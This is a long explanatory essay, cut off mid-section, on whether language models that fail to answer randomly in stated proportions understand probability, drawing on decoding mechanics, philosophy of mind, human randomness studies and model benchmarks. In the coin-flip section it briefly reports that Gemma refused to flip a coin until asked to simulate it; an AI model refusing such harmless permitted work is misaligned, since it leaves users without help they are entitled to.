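# Understanding probability and reproducing it: what counts as evidence in language models

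## What happens when a language model is told to answer at random in set proportions?

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, based on the text before it. Most requests to such a model have a best answer, but some don't because the user wants a spread of answers. Examples are a simulated survey in which 70% of respondents favour a policy, a game in which a predictable player loses, and a quiz whose correct option should not always be C. A user can ask for such a spread with a *probabilistic instruction*, which tells the model to choose among answers so that each comes up with a stated probability, such as "Say yes with probability 70%, otherwise no."

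The *target distribution* is the set of probabilities that the instruction asks for, here 70/30. The *output distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the model, as it is run, gives each answer. *Reproduction* means that the two match. A model can correctly explain what "70% of the time" means and still answer "yes" every time. Whether that failure is evidence that it doesn't understand probability depends partly on how the model produces a reply.

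### From the prompt to a "yes"

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into *token probabilities* by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, stress that this computation involves no chance. The same text, model and numerical conditions give the same probabilities.

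Chance enters afterwards, when a separate program called the decoder uses a pseudo-random number to draw one token. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. If "yes" covers the line from 0 to 0.7 and "no" covers the rest, a dart at 0.52 yields "yes" and a dart at 0.81 yields "no". The decoder adds the drawn token to the text, and the process repeats.

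To comply when it answers at once, the model must assign a probability of 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no". The decoder supplies the randomness, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) also points out, so the network only has to produce the right probabilities. This requires fairly precise raw scores. The score for "yes" must exceed the score for "no" by the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, and a lead of 5 would produce "yes" more than 99% of the time.

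The proportions sometimes have to be read after the first token. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move left" and "move right", which both start with "move", so the proportions have to appear at the next token. Also, "Yes" and "yes" are usually different tokens, so their probabilities together have to add up to 0.7.

### Temperature

Before the draw, the decoder may reshape the probabilities. The commonest control is *temperature*, written T, which sharpens or flattens them. The decoder divides every raw score by T before applying the softmax, which comes to the same thing as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. With two answers:

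P(yes at temperature T) = p(yes)^(1/T) / [p(yes)^(1/T) + p(no)^(1/T)]

If a model encodes the target exactly, with 0.7 on "yes" and 0.3 on "no", the odds of "yes" are 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Sampling at temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.6 the odds become 2.33 to the power 1/0.6, or about 4.1, and "yes" comes up about 80% of the time. At 2 they fall to about 1.53, and "yes" comes up about 60% of the time. The same formula can be solved for the probability the model would have to encode for "yes" to come up 70% of the time at a given temperature.

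| Temperature | Share of "yes" if the model encodes 0.70 | What the model must encode to deliver 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no value works |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.84 |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so decoders take the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Even a model that gave heads and tails exactly equal probability would then give the same answer every time, because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, the software breaks an exact tie by a fixed rule. Real services are slightly less repeatable because they process many users' requests together, and the grouping can shift the scores by a tiny amount. Such a shift can flip a near-tie but would not flip a 70/30 split.

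Many decoders also cut off unlikely tokens. *Top-k* keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and *top-p* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. Combined with a low temperature, this can remove a minority answer entirely. Aboulalaâ reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, documents a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p threshold of 0.95. At those settings, a model that encodes 70% "yes" and 30% "no" still outputs "no" about one time in five. If the model encodes 90% and 10%, the temperature raises "yes" to 97.5%. That alone exceeds the threshold, so the decoder always removes "no".

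A tester therefore needs to know the settings, but often cannot choose them. According to Aboulalaâ, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set temperature to 1 by default for programmers who call their models directly, but do not disclose what their chat products use. Several recent models do not accept other values. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. GPT-5 nano accepts only a temperature of 1, according to a user's error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

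### When the model reasons before it answers

Everything so far assumes that the answer comes first. Many current models write a stretch of reasoning beforehand, and the decoder draws that reasoning token by token, just as it draws the answer. The probability of "yes" is then a sum over all the reasoning texts that the model might write:

P(yes) = sum over texts of P(text) × P(yes given text)

Suppose the model can write only two texts before it answers. With probability 0.6, it writes that "yes" is the likelier answer and that it will go with that, and then always answers "yes". With probability 0.4, it writes something less decided, and then answers "yes" with probability 0.25. The total probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, exactly the proportion requested, although the model never assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 at the moment of answering.

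The model could also get the proportions wrong while its final token looks just as certain. If every text it writes ends by settling on "yes", the final token has probability 1, and so does the answer "yes" across runs. The token probabilities just before the answer cannot distinguish this model from the compliant one in a run where the compliant one has also settled on "yes". Gu and colleagues had this problem with the Qwen3 and OLMo models, whose reasoning may already have committed to a choice. To see the initial probabilities, they switched the reasoning off and asked for a bare number. This gives a cleaner measurement, but the task is somewhat different.

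The effect of temperature is harder to predict here, because temperature also acts on each token of the reasoning. The shift from 70% to 80% no longer applies, and the actual shift may be larger, smaller or in the other direction. The result is simple only at temperature 0, where the model produces the same reasoning and therefore the same answer each time, apart from the small numerical disturbances already mentioned.

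In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) write the output distribution as a sum over every response that states a given answer. Nobody can carry out the full sum for a real model. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 continuations of only twenty tokens. Arabi, Smith and Yadav therefore estimate the distribution by drawing many responses and counting how often each answer appears.

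### Three ways of asking repeatedly

There is more than one way to collect many answers, and they measure different things.

*Independent calls* are separate requests that use the same prompt and don't include one another's answers. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) use these calls to define "probabilistic instruction following". They send one prompt many times with a different random seed for the decoder each time, extract the answer from each reply, and compare the frequencies with the target. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 in one call, it does so in every call, so over many calls the frequency of "yes" settles near 70%.

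In *batch generation* the user asks for many draws in one reply, for example with "Do this ten times." Each draw after the first can depend on the earlier ones, so a model can match the proportions by keeping count. For a 70% target, it might write yes, yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, which is seven out of ten without any randomness. Ten random draws at 70% give exactly seven "yes" answers only about 27% of the time, so a model that gives seven in every batch is choosing its answers to reach that total. Gu and colleagues found one such regularity with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose batches of random digits could repeat every ten values. Because the first draw in a batch has no earlier draws to depend on, *Failure to Mix* (2025) examines it separately from the later ones.

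Repeating a question within one conversation resembles batch generation, because the service normally includes the earlier exchange in the prompt with each new message. A "no" on the fourth turn may come from a probability of 0.3 or from the three "yes" answers before it. The user's own remarks, such as "you keep saying yes", also become part of the prompt.

The instruction as worded is most naturally read as asking for independent calls, since each request asks for one answer with a 70% chance of being yes. If the instruction were "over the next ten turns, say yes 70% of the time", filling a quota of seven yeses would arguably be a fine way to follow it.

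### Measuring the mismatch

The usual measure is *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each answer. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no overlap score 1. A model that always says "yes" to the 70/30 instruction scores ½ × (|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3. One that always says "no" scores 0.7, and one that splits evenly scores 0.2. The model that encodes 70/30 perfectly but runs at temperature 0.6 scores about 0.10.

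Arabi and colleagues count replies that give neither answer as one more outcome, with a target probability of zero. If a tenth of the replies are "It depends" and the rest split 70/30, the distance is 0.10.

The same score means different things for different targets. Always choosing the most likely answer scores 0.3 on a 70/30 target, 0.5 on a fair coin and 0.8 on an even choice among five options, but only 0.1 on a 90/10 target. Jang and colleagues treat any score above 0.20 as a failure. By that threshold, always answering "yes" fails on 70/30, one of their five targets, but would pass on 90/10, which they did not include.

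Small samples also put some distance between the results and the target, even when the sampler is perfect. Ten draws from a perfect 70/30 sampler miss the target by 0.11 on average, about as much as the temperature-0.6 model misses it in the long run. With 200 draws, the average miss falls to about 0.03. Arabi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws.

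### Base models and post-trained models

The choice of model matters as much as how it is run. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Training rewards it for the probability it gave to whatever came next in real documents, so on average it does best by matching the frequencies. As Aboulalaâ remarks, if one continuation follows in 45% of similar contexts, the right probability for it is 45%. But a base model may not put 0.7 on "yes" after the example instruction, because the text that comes after such an instruction in real documents may not comply with it.

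A *post-trained model* is a base model that has had further training to follow instructions or to reason. Nearly every chat assistant is one. The stages of this training vary. The OLMo-2 models, whose developers released the whole sequence, learned first from example replies, then from comparisons between better and worse replies, and then from rewards for answers that a program could check. Arabi and colleagues observe that such rewards generally score one reply at a time, while a distribution is a property of many replies. Either a single "yes" or a single "no" is a good response to the 70/30 instruction. Post-training changes token probabilities, sometimes drastically. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the base versions of two models came much closer to even odds than the post-trained versions did.

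### Knowing the proportions and producing them

This task raises three questions that are easily confused. One is whether the model knows the target distribution. Part of this is trivial, since the prompt states the numbers. The rest concerns *conceptual understanding* of probability, which a model shows by explaining it, recognising it, calculating with it and applying it. A tester can look for this in ordinary replies, without asking the model to choose anything at random.

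Checking whether a model's output distribution matches the target takes many independent calls and a record of the settings. In a test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, described a 70/30 target correctly but then gave the same answer in all 200 calls. The *knowledge–sampling gap* is the difference between how well a model describes or recognises a distribution and how well it draws from it.

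Whether a model's answers match the stated proportions does not by itself show whether the model understands them. Suppose the prompt asks for "yes" 70% of the time. At temperature 0.6, a model that encodes 0.7 exactly will answer "yes" about 80% of the time, while a model that encodes 0.62 will come close to 70%. A base model might also put 0.7 on "yes" only because "yes" appeared in that proportion in the documents it learned from.

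## Must one be able to imitate chance in order to understand it?

A weighted coin that lands heads 70% of the time reproduces a 70/30 distribution without understanding anything, so reproduction is not sufficient for understanding. It might still be necessary, in which case a model that answers "yes" 200 times out of 200 does not understand probability, however well it explains percentages.

### What a grasp of "70%" consists in

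Someone who understands a 70% chance can usually explain it, for example as a tendency to happen in about seven of ten similar cases. They can also infer that the event fails to happen 30% of the time, that two independent events of this kind both happen 49% of the time, and that ten all happen less than 3% of the time. They can use the number to set their expectations, recognise whether a record of outcomes fits it, and perhaps produce such a record.

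The philosopher David Lewis put expectation at the centre. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) he proposed the Principal Principle, which ties chances in the world to degrees of belief:

C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

Here C is a reasonable person's initial degree of belief, A is an event such as a coin landing heads, and E is any other admissible evidence. Evidence is admissible, roughly, if it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. Someone who is certain that a coin has a 70% chance of heads should be 70% confident of heads, even if the last ten tosses came up tails. A report from someone who saw the coin land would be inadmissible, and should override the chance. Lewis thought this principle captured all we know about chance.

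If he was right, the concept of chance includes expectation and the inferences that go with it. A person who could recite the definition of 70% but was no more confident of a 70% event than of a 10% one would not understand what the number means. The principle does not involve producing random outcomes, and a person can be 70% confident of heads without being able to imitate the coin.

Explaining chance and recognising it seem less central to understanding it. Many good gamblers could not define chance to a statistician's satisfaction. Recognising chance is a form of inference, because no finite record can settle whether a process is random. As the psychologist Allen Neuringer (1986) points out in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, a random process with two equally likely outcomes is as likely to produce a million 1s in a row as any other particular sequence of that length. Recognising a random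 record therefore means judging how probable a record with its features would be if the process were random.

Language models complicate this a little because a base model's token probabilities are themselves predictions. Suppose a base model is given a story in which someone tosses a coin with a 70% chance of heads. If the model then puts 99% on "heads", this looks more like a breach of Lewis's principle than a missing skill, although the story's author chooses the outcome, so the right probability for the next word may differ from 70%. When a post-trained model has to answer at random, however, its token probabilities determine what it will do and need not match what it expects of a coin.

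### Knowing how and knowing that

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing facts. He rejected the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult a rule well or badly, so if doing it well required consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin. In Ryle's examples, a wit makes good jokes without being able to state the rules for them, and a boy who can recite the rules of chess does not know how to play unless he can make the moves.

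The model that explains 70/30 and then always answers "yes" looks a lot like that boy. Ryle even held that understanding a skilled performance takes some competence in it, so a critic of embroidery must know how to sew. But an embroiderer makes choices that the critic can judge, whereas a coin makes none and so is not a skilled performer. People show their mastery of chance by estimating, betting, planning and changing their minds. Ryle's view implies that a model must be able to do these things as well as define them, but not that it must be able to behave like a coin.

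Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, rejected Ryle's distinction. They denied that using knowledge takes a separate act of consulting it. Someone who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that this opens the door without reciting it, so the regress never starts. On their account, to know how to do something is to know, of some way, that it is a way to do it. A person can keep this knowledge after losing the ability, as a pianist might after losing her arms. By that standard, someone without a watch may still know how to follow the 70/30 instruction, because they know that one way to do it is to glance at a watch and say "yes" if the second hand is in the first 42 seconds of the minute.

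Stanley and Williamson added a condition because a person can watch a cyclist, know that *this* is a way to ride, and still not know how to ride. The person must also grasp the way under what they called a practical mode of presentation. Critics object that this condition reintroduces ability under another name, and the dispute is still open. Ryle would deny that the always-"yes" model knows how to answer at random, while Stanley and Williamson could allow that it does, but neither verdict settles whether the model understands the number.

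### The charge of merely verbal competence

A better argument for counting the failure against the model starts from how models learn. Their training text is full of explanations of percentages, so a system trained to predict text will explain them well even if it can't use the idea in any other way. A convincing test must therefore require something the text doesn't already contain. A probabilistic instruction does this, and it is an easy case because the model only has to give one word a 70% chance and another 30%. A person who can define "left" but turns right whenever someone says "turn left" has learned little more than some sentences about left. On this view, a model that can define 70% but acts as if it were 100% has likewise learned little more than some sentences about percentages.

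The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) supports part of this. Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Earlier versions of the view referred to a disposition, but Block changed this to a capacity to make the view as strong as possible before criticising it. A paralysed person, or a clever one who feigns stupidity, has the capacity to reply sensibly without being disposed to do so.

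He then imagined a machine whose programmers list every string of sentences that a typist could produce in an hour and that reads as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense. The list is enormous but finite. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet in Block's words it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the cleverness in its replies comes from the programmers. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

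Both sorts of evidence about probability are open to this objection. A table could hold a good textbook explanation of 70%. A table of seven "yes" entries and three "no" entries, with one picked at random on each request, would answer "yes" with 70% probability, as instructed. Block ruled out only a certain kind of process. He did not require intelligent beings to work as humans do, and he counted Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms as intelligent. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make a similar distinction for arithmetic. A model that had memorised a long list of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new ones, but a model that used a general method would be, even if no human used that method.

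For Ryle, to call glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not to name a hidden cause. A behaviourist would likewise treat understanding chance as a matter of what someone would do across a wide range of situations. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One could try to develop this argument by pointing to things the programmers failed to foresee, such as this week's news. Block had already answered that an intelligent castaway doesn't know the news either, and that the programmers could keep updating the machine's list of stored conversations.

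Block's example holds in principle, but nobody could build the machine, because there are more possible texts of twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe. So a model that gives long, correct answers to new questions about probability is not looking up whole conversations. But it could easily have memorised a two-line definition of "70% of the time", which is often the only evidence of understanding that anyone offers.

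Short explanations of probability therefore show only verbal competence, but it does not follow that the missing ability is producing random outcomes. People follow the instruction "turn left" mainly by turning left, whereas they use "70%" mainly to forecast, bet and draw inferences, and seldom have to behave like a 70% chance. A model that sets fair odds, notices a loaded die and revises its estimates sensibly can do more than talk about probability, even if it cannot draw from a distribution.

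### Competence and performance

Linguistics provides the usual defence of a subject that knows something but fails to show it. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language on particular occasions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives everyday examples. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and one who gets lost in a long nested sentence knows the grammar but has too little working memory to follow it. By contrast, someone who speaks only English and cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

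Developmental psychologists rely on the same distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone takes this to mean that babies have the knowledge but lack the motor control to act on it.

To avoid attributing human-style knowledge to machines, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of performance factor in language models:

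- **Extra demands of the task.** A model may assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", and yet do worse when a prompt makes it label the better sentence 1 or 2.
- **Too little computation.** A model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it can write out intermediate steps.
- **Interference.** In small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), a general method can already be in place while memorised answers still get in its way.

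Millière and Rathkopf count a task demand as extra only if it lowers performance *and* is conceptually independent of the ability under test. In a grammar test, choosing between two labels is clearly independent, since it is no part of tracking agreement between subject and verb. But it is disputed whether drawing at 70/30 is independent of understanding 70%. Blaming the 70/30 failure on a performance factor therefore assumes the answer, and the case for doing so has to rest on an account of the concept, such as Lewis's.

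The most popular way of uncovering hidden competence, measuring the probabilities a model assigns to text, also fails here. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that a model's competence lies in these probabilities and its performance in what it does when prompted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject can keep track of someone else's mistaken belief. A base model that cannot reply in the test's format may still show this competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions.

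For most abilities, a tester can look at the probabilities behind a model's reply and sometimes find knowledge that the reply doesn't show. This doesn't help when a model asked to imitate chance immediately answers "yes" every time, because the probabilities themselves are wrong, with nearly all the weight on "yes". Any hidden competence has to be found in other tasks or in the network's internal workings, which Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining in any case.

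### When performance factors become an excuse

An appeal to performance factors can explain away any failure, because "ideal conditions" can be defined so loosely. A network that fails a task today might well pass after enough retraining, but that would hardly show that it had the competence all along.

Firestone gives two cases in which limits on performance did not explain a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who picked up some words and short phrases but never the grammar. In the other case, nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all performed at or near chance. On one problem of this kind, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above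 chance after a million. Firestone checked for limits on what the networks could see, unequal answer options and images chosen to suit humans, and concluded that none of these accounted for the gap.

These appeals were respectable because someone could refute them. The defender named an obstacle, researchers removed it, and the failure remained. Excuses for a model's failure to follow probabilistic instructions should meet the same standard. Anyone who blames a low temperature has to predict that the failure will disappear at a higher one, and give up the excuse for that model if it doesn't.

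It is hard to remove an obstacle to performance without also teaching the ability being tested. In one dispute that Millière and Rathkopf recount, people had outperformed language models on grammatical agreement across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The examples may have revealed an ability the models already had or supplied part of it, and the same uncertainty applies to the people's training.

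Researchers should also judge people and language models by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner called anthropofabulation, the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of our own. Researchers who count the models' errors should also count people's errors under matched conditions, and if they excuse people's errors as slips, they may have to excuse some of the models' errors too.

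### Can people do it?

People are generally bad at imitating chance. In a 1960 experiment by Paul Bakan, which Neuringer describes, 70 undergraduates wrote down 300 imaginary tosses of a fair coin, and the runs and triplets in their sequences differed from those of a real coin. Other researchers varied the number of options, the speed, the instructions and the subjects' age, and got much the same result. Willem Wagenaar, who surveyed this literature in 1972, called producing a random series "a difficult, if not impossible task" for human subjects. People typically switch too often between heads and tails and avoid long runs.

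If all these people understood what a fair coin is, their failure to imitate one would show that production is a separate skill, but some of their errors come from mistaken beliefs. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports paid experiments in which participants overestimated how likely short sequences of flips were to be balanced between heads and tails. People who know that each toss is 50/50 still tend to think HTHTTH is more likely than HHHHHH. Someone who believes this will write unrealistic sequences even with perfect control over what they write. Because the human failure is partly one of understanding, it is a weaker precedent for defenders of the models than it first appears.

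Neuringer suspected that lack of practice explained much of the failure. He imagined a society whose members have heard violin music on the radio but have never seen a violin. None of them could play a Beethoven concerto, and a psychologist might conclude that they lacked some necessary trait. To test the idea, he had seven college students press two keys "as randomly as possible" in 60 sets of 100 presses. Each student's output differed from a computer's random numbers on at least two of five statistics. He then showed them their scores on these statistics after every set and coached them on what to change. After 166 to 483 sets with feedback, all seven completed 60 sets that were indistinguishable from the computer's on all five statistics.

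A second experiment used ten statistics, stricter tests and less coaching. The four subjects were high-school students with no training in statistics. At first, three failed all ten measures and the fourth failed eight. By the end, all four passed all ten. Neuringer then ran eight further tests on which the students had received no feedback. Two students passed all eight and two passed six. When he joined each student's last 6,000 presses into one series, all four failed tests for dependence between presses four and five places apart.

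The students had acquired a real but limited skill that extended somewhat beyond the statistics they had trained on. The skill faded when the seven college students later worked without feedback. Only two still passed all five tests, although the seven failed an average of one test, compared with four before training. These results do not prove that the students' understanding stayed the same while their skill improved. Neuringer allowed that some of them may have begun with a different idea of "random" and corrected it. He also cited an older finding that mathematically sophisticated subjects produced more nearly random numbers than naive ones, which suggests that knowledge helps.

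Pigeons show more clearly that imitating chance and understanding it are separate abilities. In Neuringer's work with Suzanne Page, pigeons pecked highly variable sequences on two keys when variability earned them food, and much less variable ones when food came regardless. In a later review, *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People*, Neuringer reports that rewarding variation can bring behaviour close to the output of a random process. Yet pigeons presumably can't understand the difference between a 70% chance of rain and a 30% one.

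People also do better when an opponent can exploit predictable choices. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu (1992) had people play matching pennies repeatedly against each other. Both players choose heads or tails, one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ, and the only safe strategy is to choose each side half the time without a pattern. The players' choices were closer to random than the sequences people wrote when asked to imitate a coin. *Subjective randomization in one‐and two‐person games* (Budescu and Rapoport, 1994) reported two more experiments comparing the two settings. The players had no lesson in probability between the two tasks. The game may have motivated them more, or the opponent's moves may have distracted them from their own past choices, but both explanations concern performance rather than understanding.

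### The first imaginary toss

All these studies used long sequences, in which people can remember what they have already written. The first item in a sequence has nothing before it, so it is the closest human counterpart to a model's independent calls. *Heads or Tails?* (Bar-Hillel, Peer and Acquisti, 2014) reports that about 80% of people start with heads in several existing data sets.

The New Republic's *The Science of Explaining Heads or Tails* reports experiments by Bar-Hillel and her colleagues. Of 175 participants who predicted ten tosses, 79% began with heads, and a bonus for correct guesses made no difference. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions for another 248 participants. When the instructions mentioned heads first, 87% began with heads, and when they mentioned tails first, 69% began with tails. For an imaginary coin with one purple side and one orange side,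 between 80% and 92% chose the colour they had heard first. The researchers call this preference for whichever option comes to mind first a reachability bias.

If 79% of a group say heads, their answers are a total variation distance of 0.29 from the fair-coin distribution. That fails Jang and colleagues' threshold of 0.20 and is almost as bad as always answering "yes" to a 70/30 instruction. But no individual participant made a mistake, since "heads" is as good a prediction as "tails". It would be odd to conclude from the group's result that the participants did not know what a fair coin was.

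### Hearing a probability as a prediction

Some people misunderstand probability in a way that closely resembles the models' failure. For *Informal Conceptions of Probability* (1989), Clifford Konold interviewed 16 undergraduates about problems such as what a forecaster means by a 70% chance of rain. Some thought the forecaster meant that it would rain. Konold called this way of thinking the *outcome approach*, in which a probability is a prediction of what will happen next. A figure well above 50% means yes, one well below means no, and 50% means that nobody knows.

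Konold also asked about ten days with a 70% forecast of rain, three of which had stayed dry. That record is about as good as a forecaster's can be, because it rained on 70% of the days. Someone who takes the outcome approach would think the forecaster was wrong on the three dry days.

A listener of this kind who was told to say "yes" with probability 70% would naturally say "yes" every time. This is the best policy for prediction, since always predicting the likelier outcome of a 70/30 process is right 70% of the time, while mixing predictions in the same proportions is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An unbroken run of "yes" could therefore come from a subject with a real misconception about probability, or from one who understands it well but has mistaken an instruction to randomise for a request to predict. Konold's question about the ten days would help distinguish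 them, because only the subject with the misconception should fault the forecaster. Experiments on language models are needed to determine which explanation fits them.

### Coin flips by people and by models

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, compared six models from 2023 and 2024 with existing data on humans. They sent prompts such as "Flip a fair coin" and "Flip 20 fair coins" in separate conversations, and repeated the single flip at least 100 times per model. Gemma refused until they asked it to *simulate* the flips. The table gives the percentage of heads.

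| | One flip, temperature 1 | One flip, temperature 1.5 | First of 20 flips, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90 | 86 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 89 | 80 | 89 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 81 | 74 | 94 |
| People | – | – | about 80 |

Llama 3.1 still gave only heads at a temperature of 1.5, so a low temperature was not hiding an even split. The other models moved closer to an even split at the higher temperature, as expected, but none reached it.

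Within sequences, the models exaggerated human habits. A fair coin switches sides on about half of its tosses, and people imitating one switch about 60% of the time. Most models averaged around five switches in eight flips, or about 70% of the seven possible, even at higher temperatures. GPT-4 at temperature 0 often just alternated heads and tails, and Llama 3 opened 97.4% of its sequences with the same four flips, HTHH. Most models' sequences were also easier to predict from the preceding seven flips than people's.

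The models resemble people less than these averages suggest. People favour the side that the instructions mention first, whereas at temperature 1.5 Qwen began with heads 47% of the time when the instructions mentioned heads first and 91% when they mentioned tails first. Llama 3 switched sides 65% of the time when it wrote its flips with spaces between them, but only 38% when it wrote them as one unbroken string. If the switching came from a settled belief that coins alternate, it should not depend on formatting.

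The models do not seem to be copying human coin sequences either. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched 500,000 documents from each of two large text collections, one of them Wikipedia, and found no sequence of ten or more flips. The models also switched too often when the prompt described random walks, dice or the assignment of patients to treatments instead of coins. Van Koevering and Kleinberg conclude that the models learned some broader pattern about random choices between two outcomes, but do not claim to know the mechanism.

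### Where the human parallel fails

The human studies establish that a person can know what a fair coin is and still be unable to imitate one. Failing to reproduce chance is therefore not proof of failing to understand it. The studies do not show that any particular model, like those people, understands chance but cannot imitate it, because the obstacles to imitation are different for models.

A person who tosses an imaginary coin has no evident source of chance to consult and cannot easily forget the previous answers. Researchers have blamed people's failure to imitate chance on limited memory for how often each option has come up and on an inability to ignore earlier responses. Neither explanation can apply to a model's first answer in a fresh conversation, because separate calls share no memory and there are no earlier answers to balance or ignore. The model also has a source of chance,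 since the decoder draws the token at random. Three other explanations from the human research could still apply: a mistaken idea of randomness, a pull towards the most available option, and a habit of interpreting probabilities as predictions. The first and third are at least partly failures of understanding.

Batch generation is closer to the human task because the model has its earlier flips in context, and it also produces the errors that most resemble people's.

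Models also have difficulties of their own. A person who has to say "yes" 70% of the time can keep a tally, or say "yes" on weekdays and "no" at weekends, which gives 71%. A model can't do either across independent calls. If it answers immediately, it has to give "yes" a probability of 70% on every call, which no human subject in any of these experiments had to do.

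## What shows that a model understands probability, apart from its random choices?

If the concept of chance consists mainly of expectations and inferences, as Lewis's principle suggests, a model can show that it understands chance by answering questions that have correct answers. Researchers have asked models to prove theorems about random processes, read tables of counts, estimate a coin's bias from its flips, and give several probabilities that must be consistent with each other. A model could do well on any one of these tests without understanding probability, but a shortcut that works on one test often fails on another.

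### Proofs about random processes

*Randomized Algorithms* is a 1995 graduate textbook by Rajeev Motwani and Prabhakar Raghavan about programs that make random choices. In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned its exercises into 253 formal statements and asked four models to prove them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 66.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 62.1%, GPT-5 Thinking 47.4% and Grok 4 33.2%.

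The ranking depends on how one counts attempts that ended without a proof, for instance because time ran out. Grok 4 had 133 such attempts, but 84 of the 120 proofs it finished passed, or 70%, compared with 52% for GPT-5 Thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked all the proofs, including its own. The researchers checked a fifth of its marks and would accept disagreement on up to 20% of those, so small differences between models mean little.

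One exercise, which goes back to John von Neumann, is to get a fair coin toss from a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p. The solution is to flip the coin twice, count heads–tails as "heads" and tails–heads as "tails", and start again after two heads or two tails. This is fair because heads–tails and tails–heads both have probability p(1 − p), whatever p is. Each pair of flips gives a result with probability 2p(1 − p), so the method takes 1/(2p(1 − p)) pairs on average, or 1/(p(1 − p)) flips. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, that is 1/0.21, or about 4.8 flips.

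All four models derived this figure, but their prompt gave them both the procedure and the figure, so they only had to check it. In the second half of the exercise, with less help from the prompt, they had to extend the procedure to get as many fair tosses as possible out of n flips. GPT-5 Thinking, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all divided the flips into pairs, applied the same trick to each pair and wrongly claimed that nothing could do better. In four flips, HHTT and TTHH are equally likely, so they could supply another fair toss, but the pairing method throws both away. Gemini 3 Pro gave the general principle that all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely, whatever p is.

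A model can easily learn von Neumann's trick from its training text, which may well include the exercises in a thirty-year-old textbook too. Explaining why the trick works is a better test. The three models that stopped at pairs may have been careless, but their proofs are what one would expect from a memorised procedure. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence of understanding, but Gemini also named two published methods for extracting the extra tosses, so it may have been recalling a known result.

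### Reading a distribution from a table

Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, tested six models on invented distributions. A typical prompt has three variables, X (A or B), Y (C or D) and Z (E, F or G), and lists how often each combination came up in 60 observations. The model then has to find the most frequent combination, estimate the probabilities or generate new samples.

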